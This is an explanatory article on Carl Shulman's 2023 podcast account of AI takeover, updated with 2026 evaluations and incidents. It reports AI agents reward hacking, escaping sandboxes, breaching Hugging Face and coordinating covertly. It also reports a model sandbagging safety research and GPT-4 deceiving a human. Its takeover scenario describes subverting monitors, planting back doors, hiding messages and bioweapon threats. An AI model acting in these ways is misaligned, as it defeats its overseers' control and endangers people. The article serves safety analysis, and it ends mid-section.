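# Carl Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2023: AI takeover, alignment and the far future

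## The interview and the first step of the scenario: losing control of the computers

Carl Shulman studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could affect the world over the long run. In 2023 he was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, and a research associate at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He kept a low profile. Dwarkesh Patel introduced him in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* as the source of many earlier guests' biggest ideas, and said this was only Shulman's second podcast appearance.

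Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, split a conversation of seven or eight hours into two episodes. The first, released on 14 June 2023, dealt mainly with how AI progress could speed up. The second, released on 26 June, runs for three hours and seven minutes. In it, Shulman described how misaligned AIs could take power, put the chance of a forcible takeover at one in four or one in five, explained why he did not put it higher, and talked about the far future. A misaligned AI has motives that differ from what its developers intended, in ways that could lead it to act against those developers. In a forcible takeover, AIs overthrow the world's governments by force or deceit. Shulman's estimate did not include futures in which people willingly share power with AIs.

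The takeover scenario builds on the first episode, where Shulman argued for an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration that begins when AIs do much of the research that improves AI. His evidence came from the history of computer hardware. Over one long period, the computing power that a dollar buys grew about a millionfold, while the research effort behind it grew 18-fold. A millionfold is about twenty doublings and 18-fold is a little over four, so each doubling of effort produced between four and five doublings of computing power. With human researchers this looks like diminishing returns, since the workforce has to keep growing. But if AIs do the research, twice the computing power runs twice as many researchers. Each doubling of computing power is then more than enough to produce the next, and the doublings come faster until some other input runs short. Shulman placed the start of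 this well before AIs match people at everything, at the point where AI raises researchers' output by 50 or 100 per cent. By then AIs would be writing much of the software that later AIs run on, which matters for the takeover scenario in the second episode.

### Why sketch a takeover in detail

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Shulman told Patel that people who discuss AI takeover often leave out the concrete mechanisms, and that this is a sticking point for some listeners. He thought researchers were far more willing to discuss such risks than they had been ten or twenty years before. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, had just left Google to talk freely about the danger, and Yoshua Bengio, another founder, had signed an open letter calling for a pause.

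Shulman's method borrows from Monte Carlo estimation, which draws many random samples from a distribution instead of calculating a result exactly. He reasoned that if a takeover is quite likely, then a good share of possible futures contain one, and anyone who tries should be able to sketch rough, coherent outlines of such futures without great difficulty.

Patel raised an objection on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and earlier guest who puts the danger much higher than Shulman does. You can be sure that a far stronger chess program will beat you, but you can't say how, because if you could foresee its moves you would play as well as it does. Shulman agreed that nobody can predict the moves but said that people can still predict the strategies. Strong chess players build a better position and later use it to capture pieces, and a weaker player can know this and still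 lose. Similarly, nobody can name the software flaw an AI would use, but people know a good deal about how hacking works, how laboratories innovate and how politicians gain power. For politics, he suggested assuming as a lower bound that the AI does at least as well as effective human politicians, and asking how much leverage that would give it.

The reply seems right, but the method is better at ruling takeover out than at showing that it is likely. If nobody could sketch a coherent route, that would count against the whole idea. Sketching one shows only that takeover is possible, because people can also invent coherent stories about unlikely events, and every added step is another chance for the story to fail. Each step therefore has to be assessed separately.

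### Checks that run as software

Shulman began with hacking because training and supervision must have failed at some point before AIs could use physical force. By the time AIs are turning robots on people or holding territory, they will have done many things that their developers never wanted. Developers train AIs by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's internal numbers step by step towards behaviour that scores better. An AI that was openly hostile during training would score badly, and gradient descent would train the hostility out.

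In Carl Shulman's takeover scenario, humans first lose control of the computers that AIs run on. He supposes that training has left many AIs with an interest in taking over, for instance because they could then set their own reward to whatever they liked. The safeguards against this are mostly software. One program updates the network in response to human feedback, and others monitor what the AI does on the internet. Interpretability tools, which try to read what a network represents or computes from its internal activity, are also software, as is any future lie detector built on them. An AI that can hack the servers it runs on can alter all of these safeguards. It may not even need to break in, because AIs that a company employs to write the next generation's algorithms or operating environment can leave weaknesses there for later use.

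After that the AIs control the supervising software, so they no longer have to hide their digital actions from it. The people in charge notice nothing. In Shulman's words, "we get happy reports" and see only "a Potemkin village". Companies believe that they have solved alignment and go on to cure diseases, and governments expand their AI programmes so as not to fall behind. Shulman argues that people can lose hard power over the AIs, meaning the physical ability to override them, well before anyone finds out. Someone could still walk into the building and cut the power, but nobody would see a reason to.

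Patel kept returning to the idea of an AI escaping, and asked what it would do once its weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, were out on the internet. Shulman said the scenario did not depend on escape, because the AIs take over the servers where they are supposed to be, while people continue to supply the electricity, the chips and the next round of improvements. By staying, the AIs keep the use of giant server farms. The world has only so many of these and all of them are easy to find, so an escaped AI would have to manage without them.

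Shulman noted that many safety schemes rely on the hope that at least one AI will do as people direct and police the rest. If all of the AIs would gain from a takeover, those meant to police the others have the same reason to stay quiet, and they can all act at once. When Patel asked how they would coordinate, Shulman thought that people could do little to prevent it: AIs could encrypt messages, plant references that mean nothing to a human reader, or leave information in public web pages, scientific papers and company networks. Coordination is less straightforward than Patel found it, because AIs might compete over when the takeover happens. Shulman had said a few minutes earlier that an older generation of AIs could expect a newer one to replace it.

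Patel also doubted that anyone would give a single AI full access to everything. Shulman answered that layers of mediation don't protect anyone if AIs designed the layers to be vulnerable "from the bottom up". To persuade sceptical listeners, Patel told a story about Ken Thompson, who created the Unix operating system with Dennis Ritchie. As Patel remembered it, Thompson revealed on receiving the Turing Award that he had given himself access to every Unix machine. Thompson claimed less in his lecture, printed in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described altering a compiler, the program that turns readable code into machine code, so that it secretly added a back door to Unix's login program and passed the alteration on to later compilers, leaving no trace in the readable code. The accurate version supports Shulman's argument better than Patel's does, because Shulman worries about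 tools that build their own successors, and Thompson had shown that a flaw can survive in such a chain after all visible signs of it are gone.

Shulman expected competition to make companies less cautious about these risks. If several firms are within months of one another, each can reason that holding back would only let a rival who is no more careful take the same gamble. He wanted governments to stop that race, for example with safety inspections before each larger training run, but he conceded that officials might set the standard too low or side with the wrong experts.

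### What AIs had done by December 2026

In June 2023 no AI could have carried out the first step. Three and a half years later parts of it can be measured, and the most direct measurement is in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute is a British government body that tests leading models. Zero Energy imitates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Its builders followed standard defensive practice and, unlike in earlier tests, planted no weak route for a model to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 attempts without human help. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median success took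 GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. No model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

The test conditions helped the models. The institute removed the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Nobody, human or AI, was on hand to respond to an intruder. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. This mistake matters less for Shulman's scenario than for ordinary crime, since his AIs begin on the inside. The absence of defenders is a bigger limitation. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) concludes that without them the test cannot show whether a model could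 avoid detection or keep its access, and Shulman's AIs have to do both for months. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' raw ability. It also judged that they support OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber risk rating, "Critical", which applies to, among others, models that can devise and carry out new attacks on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

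The evidence is weaker for Shulman's other route, in which AIs corrupt software that later systems will run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reported that the model created fake identities and put malicious code into mock open-source projects in 29.2 per cent of another set of the institute's simulations. The tests touched no real systems. Slipping a hidden flaw past the engineers who build an AI's successor would be much harder.

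The best evidence on whether models can stay hidden dates from the spring. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, studied how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use their unreleased models internally. According to a May 2026 summary by the podcast host Robert Wiblin, models at all four companies could have started small unsanctioned operations, using roughly the computing power that an employee can reach, but could not have kept them hidden from a serious investigation or made them hard to shut down. David Rein of METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic imagining himself as a hostile version of Claude, the company's AI. He found plenty of gaps in the monitoring, but still expected a misbehaving model to give itself away within days or at most weeks. He also wrote out 32 strategies for evading the monitoring, half of them effective, and the best internal models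 could barely tell which would work. All of this predates GPT-6 Astra, so it is a weak guide to what models could hide by December.

Then, in July, agents (AIs that pursue a task over many steps) did leave a test environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during cybersecurity tests the company's models got round the controls that cut them off from the internet, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. That cluster supported the isolated machines where agents carry out their tasks. This comes closer to Shulman's first step than any other incident that companies have disclosed, because the agents took control of part of the system that should have contained them. Rewriting the software that trains and monitors a model would have been a further step.

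The people in charge were slow to understand what was happening. Agents had begun leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service on 12 May. One OpenAI team saw some of this late that month, but the leaders who handled an outage on 5 July did not know what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiped the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were online and writing to one another again. An automatic alert on 19 July led investigators to uncover all of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that in a separate test another internal model found access that earlier agents had left behind and used it to make itself an administrator. The false sense of security lasted for weeks without the agents having to forge any reports. The alert did work, though, which it would not have done in Shulman's scenario.

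The agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over. OpenAI says a primary driver was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. Many agents already had the answer they needed but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. The incident is weak evidence for a shared wish to take over, and rather stronger evidence for Shulman's assumption that training for reward can produce AIs that treat security controls as obstacles. Some agents drifted from their own task and began to collect access and credentials for the group, which is closer to his scenario.

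Anthropic's incidents provide even less evidence about motive. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The oldest of the three models recognised that its target was real and carried on. The next suspected that its target was real but then concluded that it was not, and the newest stopped once it was convinced that its target was real. Anthropic warns against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a further case, from the AI Security Institute's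 testing, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

Events support Shulman more strongly on coordination. OpenAI had set most of these agents to work alone. They found one another through traces in a shared service, much as he had guessed, divided up the work and took on each other's goals. When one agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. An AI that polices its peers would have told it not to. But the agents coordinated clumsily, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause. Working together on a test that all of them are stuck on is also much easier than agreeing on when to move against their developers.

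OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, which had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and keeps more reliably to what it has permission to do. But *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that the same model had quietly underperformed on safety research, including red-teaming, where testers attack a system to find its faults. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. This matters for the favourable reports because a company that uses AIs to look for faults in AIs may mistake a deliberately weak search for a clean result. Monitors might also side with the models they watch. Developers can partly guard against this by planting known examples of bad behaviour and checking whether the monitor flags them. According to Wiblin, as of May the companies mostly did not yet regard such collusion as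 a problem and were not running these checks at scale.

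## From control of computers to power over governments

AIs that secretly control their own servers still depend on machines that people can unplug. In the rest of his takeover scenario, Carl Shulman describes two ways such AIs could gain hard power over whole societies. In a delayed takeover, the AIs stay hidden while people build the robots and factories that the AIs will later control. In an early takeover, they act before such robots exist and have to rely on threats, bargains and human allies.

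### Waiting for the robots

In the delayed scenario, the AIs hardly need to do anything people would object to. Shulman told Patel that people who trusted their AIs would keep building chip factories, computers and robots until AI-run machines far outmatched everything under direct human control. Then a government would give an order to its largely automated military, and the military would not obey. Shulman expects AIs and robots to speed up robot production, so that army might be only a few months old.

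Shulman thought states would authorise all this because they distrust one another. The United States, the European Union, Russia and China share an interest in not letting AI overthrow them, but each also has people arguing that it must not fall behind. A power that stayed out of the industrial expansion would be helpless against one that took part. A country with a lead of a year or two can hold back from building dangerous robots, but the pressure to build them grows as its rivals catch up. No one would have to build a formal army, because AIs would also be running the civilian factories and robots. Patel hoped that AI might help states check one another's intentions. Shulman agreed that it could, but not in this scenario, where the AIs giving the advice are already working against the people who ask for it.

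Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described similar scenarios to 80,000 Hours in 2025. In the one he finds most plausible, people give the AIs everything they need, while the AIs sabotage alignment research but are otherwise useful. In another, the United States and China build vast robot armies to compete with each other, and the armies seize power. Greenblatt also pointed out that an off switch, the obvious remedy, would have to work from a distance without the robots being able to block the signal, and would have to resist tampering by AIs that may be very clever.

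The delayed branch needs no exotic weapons, but the AIs must keep their secret until the building is finished. Shulman thought some might not wait, because the longer they wait, the greater the chance that people discover them or that newer AIs replace them. Greenblatt gives similar reasons and adds that if people slow progress down, an AI that already has a good chance of winning may be impatient and prefer to try now. He sees some hope in this, because people could catch an early attempt, study it and use it to convince others of the danger.

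### Acting before the robots exist

AIs without robots of their own would favour methods that depend more on knowledge than on equipment. Stealing money is a modest example. Shulman mentioned North Korea, whose government raises revenue by stealing around the world, using hackers far less capable than those of the United States or China. Patel objected that the financial system is full of delays and rules, and that opening a bank account requires a physical person. Shulman conceded that nobody could build a national military with stolen billions. The money would instead pay people, some of them criminals, to do smaller jobs without knowing who was employing them.

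Biological weapons matter far more to the scenario. Shulman thought they depended less on large equipment than other weapons of mass destruction, since nuclear weapons require equipment and facilities such as centrifuges and uranium mines. The Soviet Union put about 50,000 people into a biological weapons programme but, by his account, did not get very far with the technology of the day. He expected AIs that had been through an intelligence explosion to have much greater scientific ability.

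In this scenario the weapon serves mainly as a deterrent. A government that found out about the misaligned AIs could still destroy the server farms, but it might hesitate if the AIs had shown that they could kill most of its citizens. Patel thought governments would see that losing most of their population was better than losing all power to AI. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing under uncertainty. Resistance would mean certain death now, while surrender would leave some chance of catching up later, or of the AIs keeping an unverifiable promise to treat people well. The AIs could also protect those who surrendered while others died, which would make resistance even less appealing. He thought the threat would deter many of the measures people might otherwise take, but would not be enough for a takeover by itself.

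AIs could also offer rewards. Shulman argued that if the leading powers distrust each other too much to be careful with AI, countries that lag behind them may pay a great deal for the newest systems. AIs that had taken over American servers could copy themselves elsewhere and offer North Korea, Russia or China technology in return for workers and sites to build robots and server farms that the AIs would control. Some benefits could be immediate and easy to check, so a government would have less need to trust the AIs. A government that refused would also have to worry that another would accept.

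Patel doubted that any government would be stupid enough to help AIs build robot armies, though he could imagine AIs getting around this by posing as a human criminal group. Shulman said that one might hope so, but that the AIs would have plenty of arguments, such as that keeping humanity alive would take few of their resources. Through hacking, they would also know a great deal about the people they were negotiating with, and they might threaten a leader's life. Patel then gave a human example that weakened his own objection. Lyndon Johnson persuaded Southern conservatives for decades that he was their ally, then did the opposite of what they wanted as president.

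Shulman compared an AI takeover to the conquistadors' overthrow of the Aztec empire, an analogy he had taken from the writing of an OpenAI employee. The Spaniards had better weapons but were too few to win alone. They won because peoples who resented Aztec rule joined them. Most of the soldiers on the winning side were local, and the Spaniards later subjugated these allies as well. In the same way, competing human factions could carry out much of an AI takeover while each pursued its own interests.

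The analogy is good evidence that a small force with better technology can win by joining other people's quarrels. It is weaker evidence about governments today, because they know how that alliance ended and the Aztecs' enemies could not have. But Patel's own example suggests that knowing how such alliances end is not always enough. The British East India Company allied with one Indian kingdom against another and expanded slowly across the subcontinent, so later rulers had plenty of time to see the pattern.

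AIs would need fewer allies if they could make each one stronger. Shulman recalled that American forces in the Iraq wars destroyed their opponents at a ratio of about 100 to 1, largely because their weapons were accurate. Better software could improve the aim of existing weapons long before factories produced new ones. It might also find the submarines and mobile launchers that let a country retaliate after a nuclear attack. If it did, the AIs' allies could quickly become too dangerous to attack. This is one of the more speculative parts of the scenario, because better analysis helps only if sensors have picked up something to analyse. Shulman was more cautious about propaganda, which Patel had suggested as another tool. He said that people resist persuasion and that no single method would be a "magic weapon".

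Patel's best counterexamples were the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who beat the United States with old weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position in both wars, but their ethical, legal and reputational limits kept them from suppressing local, person-to-person violence. He expected AIs to be overwhelmingly strong at this. The world already has billions of smartphones, and AIs could monitor all of their recordings. He also cited an idea from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* that people could be made to wear devices that an AI can use to kill them remotely. This is a convincing answer about what happens once AIs hold territory and control the skies. It gives no reason to think that they would get that far, and Shulman himself concluded that people would have to stop a takeover much earlier.

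### Copies, factories and chips

Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to die, and Shulman thought it might work badly on misaligned AIs. Developers constantly create and delete copies of a model during training, so goals that persist through training probably don't depend on any one copy surviving. AIs with such goals could accept losing nearly all their copies if some remained with the means to rebuild. Patel compared this to worker ants dying to save their queen. Rival AI factions would have more to lose, because a ruinous fight between two of them would benefit a third.

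To rebuild, the AIs would need what Shulman called a seed, a remote facility with tools that can make more tools. It would only have to produce more parts than it lost to wear, not match today's specialised factories, and it could then grow until it had replaced the industry that the war destroyed. Once the AIs had a few such sites, nothing would stop them from using weapons of mass destruction on everyone else. Shulman called the seed an extreme technological demand. With current technology it would have to be very large, so a compact one would depend on advances that the AIs made themselves. Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours that human loyalists, or people whom the AIs kept alive as forced labour, might take the place of robots.

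Until a seed exists, though, ordinary deterrence should still apply. AIs that need people to run power stations and make chips would destroy their own future by killing those people, so governments would have reason to doubt the threat. The bioweapon deterrent is therefore least credible in the early branch, where the AIs need it most. The AIs could still frighten a government that was unsure how far along their preparations were.

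Patel asked whether fragile supply chains would make AIs easy to disrupt. That fragility is a real constraint on the AIs in the early branch, but it hardly matters in the delayed branch, because normal industry builds everything they need. Shulman thought the main value of a concentrated supply chain was that governments could regulate it before any of this began.

Patel also wondered whether a giant model could run on a gaming computer hidden somewhere. Shulman said that storing it would be easy, since hard disks are cheap. Running it is harder, because AI chips have little fast memory relative to the amount of arithmetic they can do. A leading chip in 2023 could perform hundreds of trillions of operations a second but held only 80 or 160 gigabytes. If a model's weights take up 80 terabytes, it needs 1,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold one copy, and that many chips are hard to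 hide.

The protection depends heavily on the size of the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on 13 of the same chips. Shulman expected AIs to shrink models by distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce what a larger one can do. The small model loses some abilities, but a model that steers a military vehicle doesn't need most of GPT-4's knowledge. AIs that could make their own chips could also build them with more memory. A takeover is therefore most vulnerable in its early phase, which Shulman took as a reason to expect it to begin in secret.

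### Evidence on AI and biological weapons

Developers already test whether their models can help make biological weapons, an ability that is part of the early branch of Shulman's scenario. They test for it mainly because a person might misuse a model, whereas Shulman was concerned with AIs acting for themselves, so the results are only indirect evidence about his scenario.

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology and chemistry and activated the corresponding safeguards, according to its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025). Both of its GPT-6.2 models are also rated High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it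 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had passed the first threshold but not the second, "with some uncertainty". The weapon in Shulman's scenario, which could kill most people on Earth, would presumably have to be new, so CB-2 is the more relevant threshold.

Mythos 5.2, released in November, also fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement and quoted Anthropic's results. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to mistake minor variations on existing work for new ideas. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have crossed the threshold.

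The companies restrict who can use these abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When the first Fable model came out in June, questions on some sensitive topics went to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). These safeguards also stopped harmless work. Constantin reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the company cut its biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August but still barred research with both peaceful and dangerous uses.

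SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and found gaps in its safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts the model at about 61 per cent on a set of difficult virology questions, where experts score 21.6 per cent, but reports no distinct step change from earlier models. With the outer filters off, an early version rarely refused one class of dangerous request. OpenAI then supplied a version that always refused. All of these measures assume that the developer controls the software, and by this point in Shulman's scenario people have lost that control.

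The largest trial with real laboratory work found little benefit from AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of stand-in tasks. Everyone could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of mid-2025 without their safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). These numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped.

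*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the AI's advice was often wrong, so the trial is weak evidence that written advice cannot replace hands-on skill. In one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had reached the hands-on stage with the right materials, but the reanalysis found only 29 whose plan could have worked. Twelve succeeded, which is 41 per cent of 29 but only 21 per cent of 56. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger benefit. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience to keep people safe.

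The benefit is already large on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial in which Claude Opus 4 produced a 2.53-fold gain, after earlier trials of other models had found no significant gain. These figures measure different things, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing written tests directly with laboratory trials.

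Some developers' trials are too weak to support firm conclusions. The AI company Reflection had novices write plans with either its own model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. The company concludes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that neither model gives material help, but concedes that the study was small and its results were not statistically significant. Comparing two models also cannot show how much either helps relative to using no AI.

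People have meanwhile begun to use models in worrying ways. CBS News reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose work with Claude could support weapons development (*Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026) counts five cases in *Anthropic report*. People chose the research in all five, so these cases are not evidence of what an AI would attempt by itself.

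Trials with novices may understate what an AI could do on its own. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often beat the novices they were meant to help, because the novices did not get the models to perform at their best. An AI with stolen money could also hire trained staff, whom these trials leave out. It would still need people or robots to do the physical work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes the closest test to Shulman's case, which measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Even a perfect score would not show how the model would handle real equipment and failed experiments. In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that models tested by the AI Security Institute answered biology questions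 better than before but still struggled to complete a whole design task.

Whether an AI would want to use such abilities is a separate question. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment separately from the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The company has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because the incidents in cybersecurity tests left it less certain.

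## Why Shulman thought takeover less likely than not: lie detection and a second chance at alignment

Carl Shulman told Patel that he might put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Patel, who had just listened to an hour of takeover scenarios, was surprised that the figure was not higher. In the 2000s Shulman might have said 10 per cent, partly because he expected people to have much longer to build movements and prepare. He had hoped for 40 or 50 years, but only about 15 years later AI was advancing very fast. His reasons for hope concern the period before AIs take over the computers they run on.

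### Two routes to safety

On the first route, the AIs that begin to automate research never develop hostile motives. They grow out of weaker systems with little situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what they are and what is happening to them. Simple reward signals can also produce roughly the right motives. Hunger, for example, gets people to eat fairly well despite its weaknesses. Developers can also apply far more pressure than evolution did, by creating situations in which a slightly dishonest AI would give itself away.

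On the second route, some AIs do turn hostile, but people still control the servers. They make the untrusted AIs work on alignment and check the results, hoping to solve the remaining problems before the AIs can break out. Shulman called this a "second saving throw", after the dice roll for escaping harm in role-playing games. He also called it "genuinely terrifying", since it might last only a few months.

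Patel asked how the 75 per cent chance of avoiding takeover divided between these routes, and Shulman said they contributed "broadly comparable chunks". If the split is exactly even, the first route succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time and fails the other 62.5 per cent. To supply the remaining 37.5 points, the second must succeed in 60 per cent of the cases where the first has failed (0.375 / 0.625). If the chance of takeover is one in five, that figure rises to about 67 per cent (0.4 / 0.6). Shulman stated neither figure, and when Patel asked how likely the last-ditch effort was to work, he talked about how to run it. His estimate depends heavily on that likelihood. If the second route worked only 30 per cent of the time, the chance of takeover would rise from 25 to about 44 per cent.

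Sixty per cent is high for a rushed effort that relies on AIs nobody trusts. Shulman's first argument for it is that people had put little effort into the problem. In 2023 perhaps a few hundred people worked on averting an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands worked on making AI more capable. If AIs could do the research, and governments required companies to spend 50 or 90 per cent of their AI budgets on safety, the effort would grow enormously. Much of the work would be obvious things people should already have done. People can also confirm many results they could not have produced themselves.

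He would rather use many small AIs, each working separately on a piece of the problem, than a few brilliant ones. A weaker AI with a narrow task would find it harder to write something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, alongside its assigned work. This approach would slow progress, and companies and countries racing one another would be reluctant to accept the delay.

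### Catching an AI that is plotting

Ordinary training can teach an AI dishonesty by accident. In the first episode, Shulman gave the example of people who dislike the truth about their religion or politics, or who give the wrong answer to the Monty Hall problem, a counterintuitive probability puzzle. If they mark true answers as bad, training favours an AI that is honest only when they would catch it lying. One remedy is to use adversarial examples, which are situations built to make a model show bad behaviour that it would otherwise hide or never display. In such a situation, an AI might wrongly think it could get away with a lie.

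Shulman admitted that good behaviour in these tests might not carry over to a real opportunity. An AI that lied compulsively would soon slip up, but one that lied only after a long series of checks convinced it that lying was safe would be much harder to tell from an honest one.

In the second episode, Shulman argues that an AI with an elaborate plot needs some idea of when to act and how to recognise a test. That knowledge is probably somewhere in the network, even if the AI sometimes gives itself a different account of its motives. Developers can ask the AI whether it can think of any situation in which a copy of it would lie or plant a back door, and reward it for answers that prove correct. If a small change to the network makes a useful confession more likely, gradient descent will make that change.

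Suppose the AI reveals that it would look for certain signs that a situation was real, such as checksums that a simulation would get wrong. Researchers could find how the network represents those checks having been passed, switch that representation on artificially, and see whether the AI misbehaved, all without building a perfect simulation. Shulman described this as inducing a hallucination and called the method relaxed adversarial training. The AI could propose such experiments itself, and people could reward the proposals that worked.

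People can also verify that an AI has succeeded without understanding how. Shulman imagined giving an AI the keyboard of a computer with no network connection and training it to break the computer's security so that a blue banana appears on the screen. If the banana appears, people know the security has failed, even if they can't find the flaw the AI used.

Researchers could use the same approach to test a neural lie detector, a tool that uses a model's internal activity to judge whether the model believes what it says. They could train an AI to say that the sky is green without setting off the detector. If the AI eventually succeeded, they would know not to rely on that detector, and governments would have a reason to hold AI back.

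All of this works only while people control the training software, because an AI that had hacked the servers could forge the results. It also assumes that the AIs try their best. Shulman thought it relatively unlikely that they could systematically hold back while training directly rewarded them for succeeding, though he wanted researchers to check. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra had quietly underperformed on safety research gives some reason to doubt that assumption, but doesn't show that the behavior would persist through training aimed at removing it.

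### Patel's objections

Patel compared the plan to giving a man an electric shock whenever a polygraph catches him lying. The man would learn to control his sweating and heartbeat, and become a better liar. Shulman replied that polygraphs measure bodily signs that people can learn to control. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a neural lie detector reads the network itself, but gradient descent also changes that network, so in one respect the AI is better able to adapt than the man. Shulman's better answer is the green-sky experiment, which would test whether the AI learns to evade the detector before anyone relies on it.

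Patel then brought up communist spies in the Manhattan Project, who did useful research to keep their jobs while passing on secrets. Shulman thought the analogy failed because the spies' job was not sabotage, and because nobody was rewiring their brains. The spies helped the project only when it suited their existing motives. Gradient descent would have made them more inclined to repeat whatever had helped the project, even if they had done it by accident.

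The hardest objection was that a crowd of weaker AIs might never solve alignment, just as a crowd of moderately clever people might never have discovered general relativity without Einstein. Shulman said that scientific output falls off gradually as ability declines, though more steeply in mathematics and theoretical physics than in most fields. He expected alignment to be more like the rest of machine learning, where experiments and engineering matter a great deal. He conceded that a big failure in the final experiments could be irrecoverable, so researchers would have to learn what they could from weaker systems.

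Patel said he was clever enough to scheme for power, though not to discover relativity. An AI might therefore be able to plot long before it could help with alignment. Shulman agreed that the idea of plotting was easy to grasp. In a test by the Alignment Research Center, GPT-4 had already claimed to have a visual impairment so that a person would solve a captcha for it.

Hiding a motive is much harder. Shulman asked Patel to imagine that he ran his podcast to spread disinformation for a foreign government, while people watched him every second and altered his brain whenever anything looked suspicious. A liar has to keep inventing a consistent story about what he was thinking, while a truthful person can just remember what happened. Shulman believed this is partly why people evolved real moral feelings, since the easiest way to keep seeming trustworthy was to be fairly trustworthy. He hoped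 training could push AIs in the same direction, under far more surveillance than people faced as they evolved.

### Partial alignment

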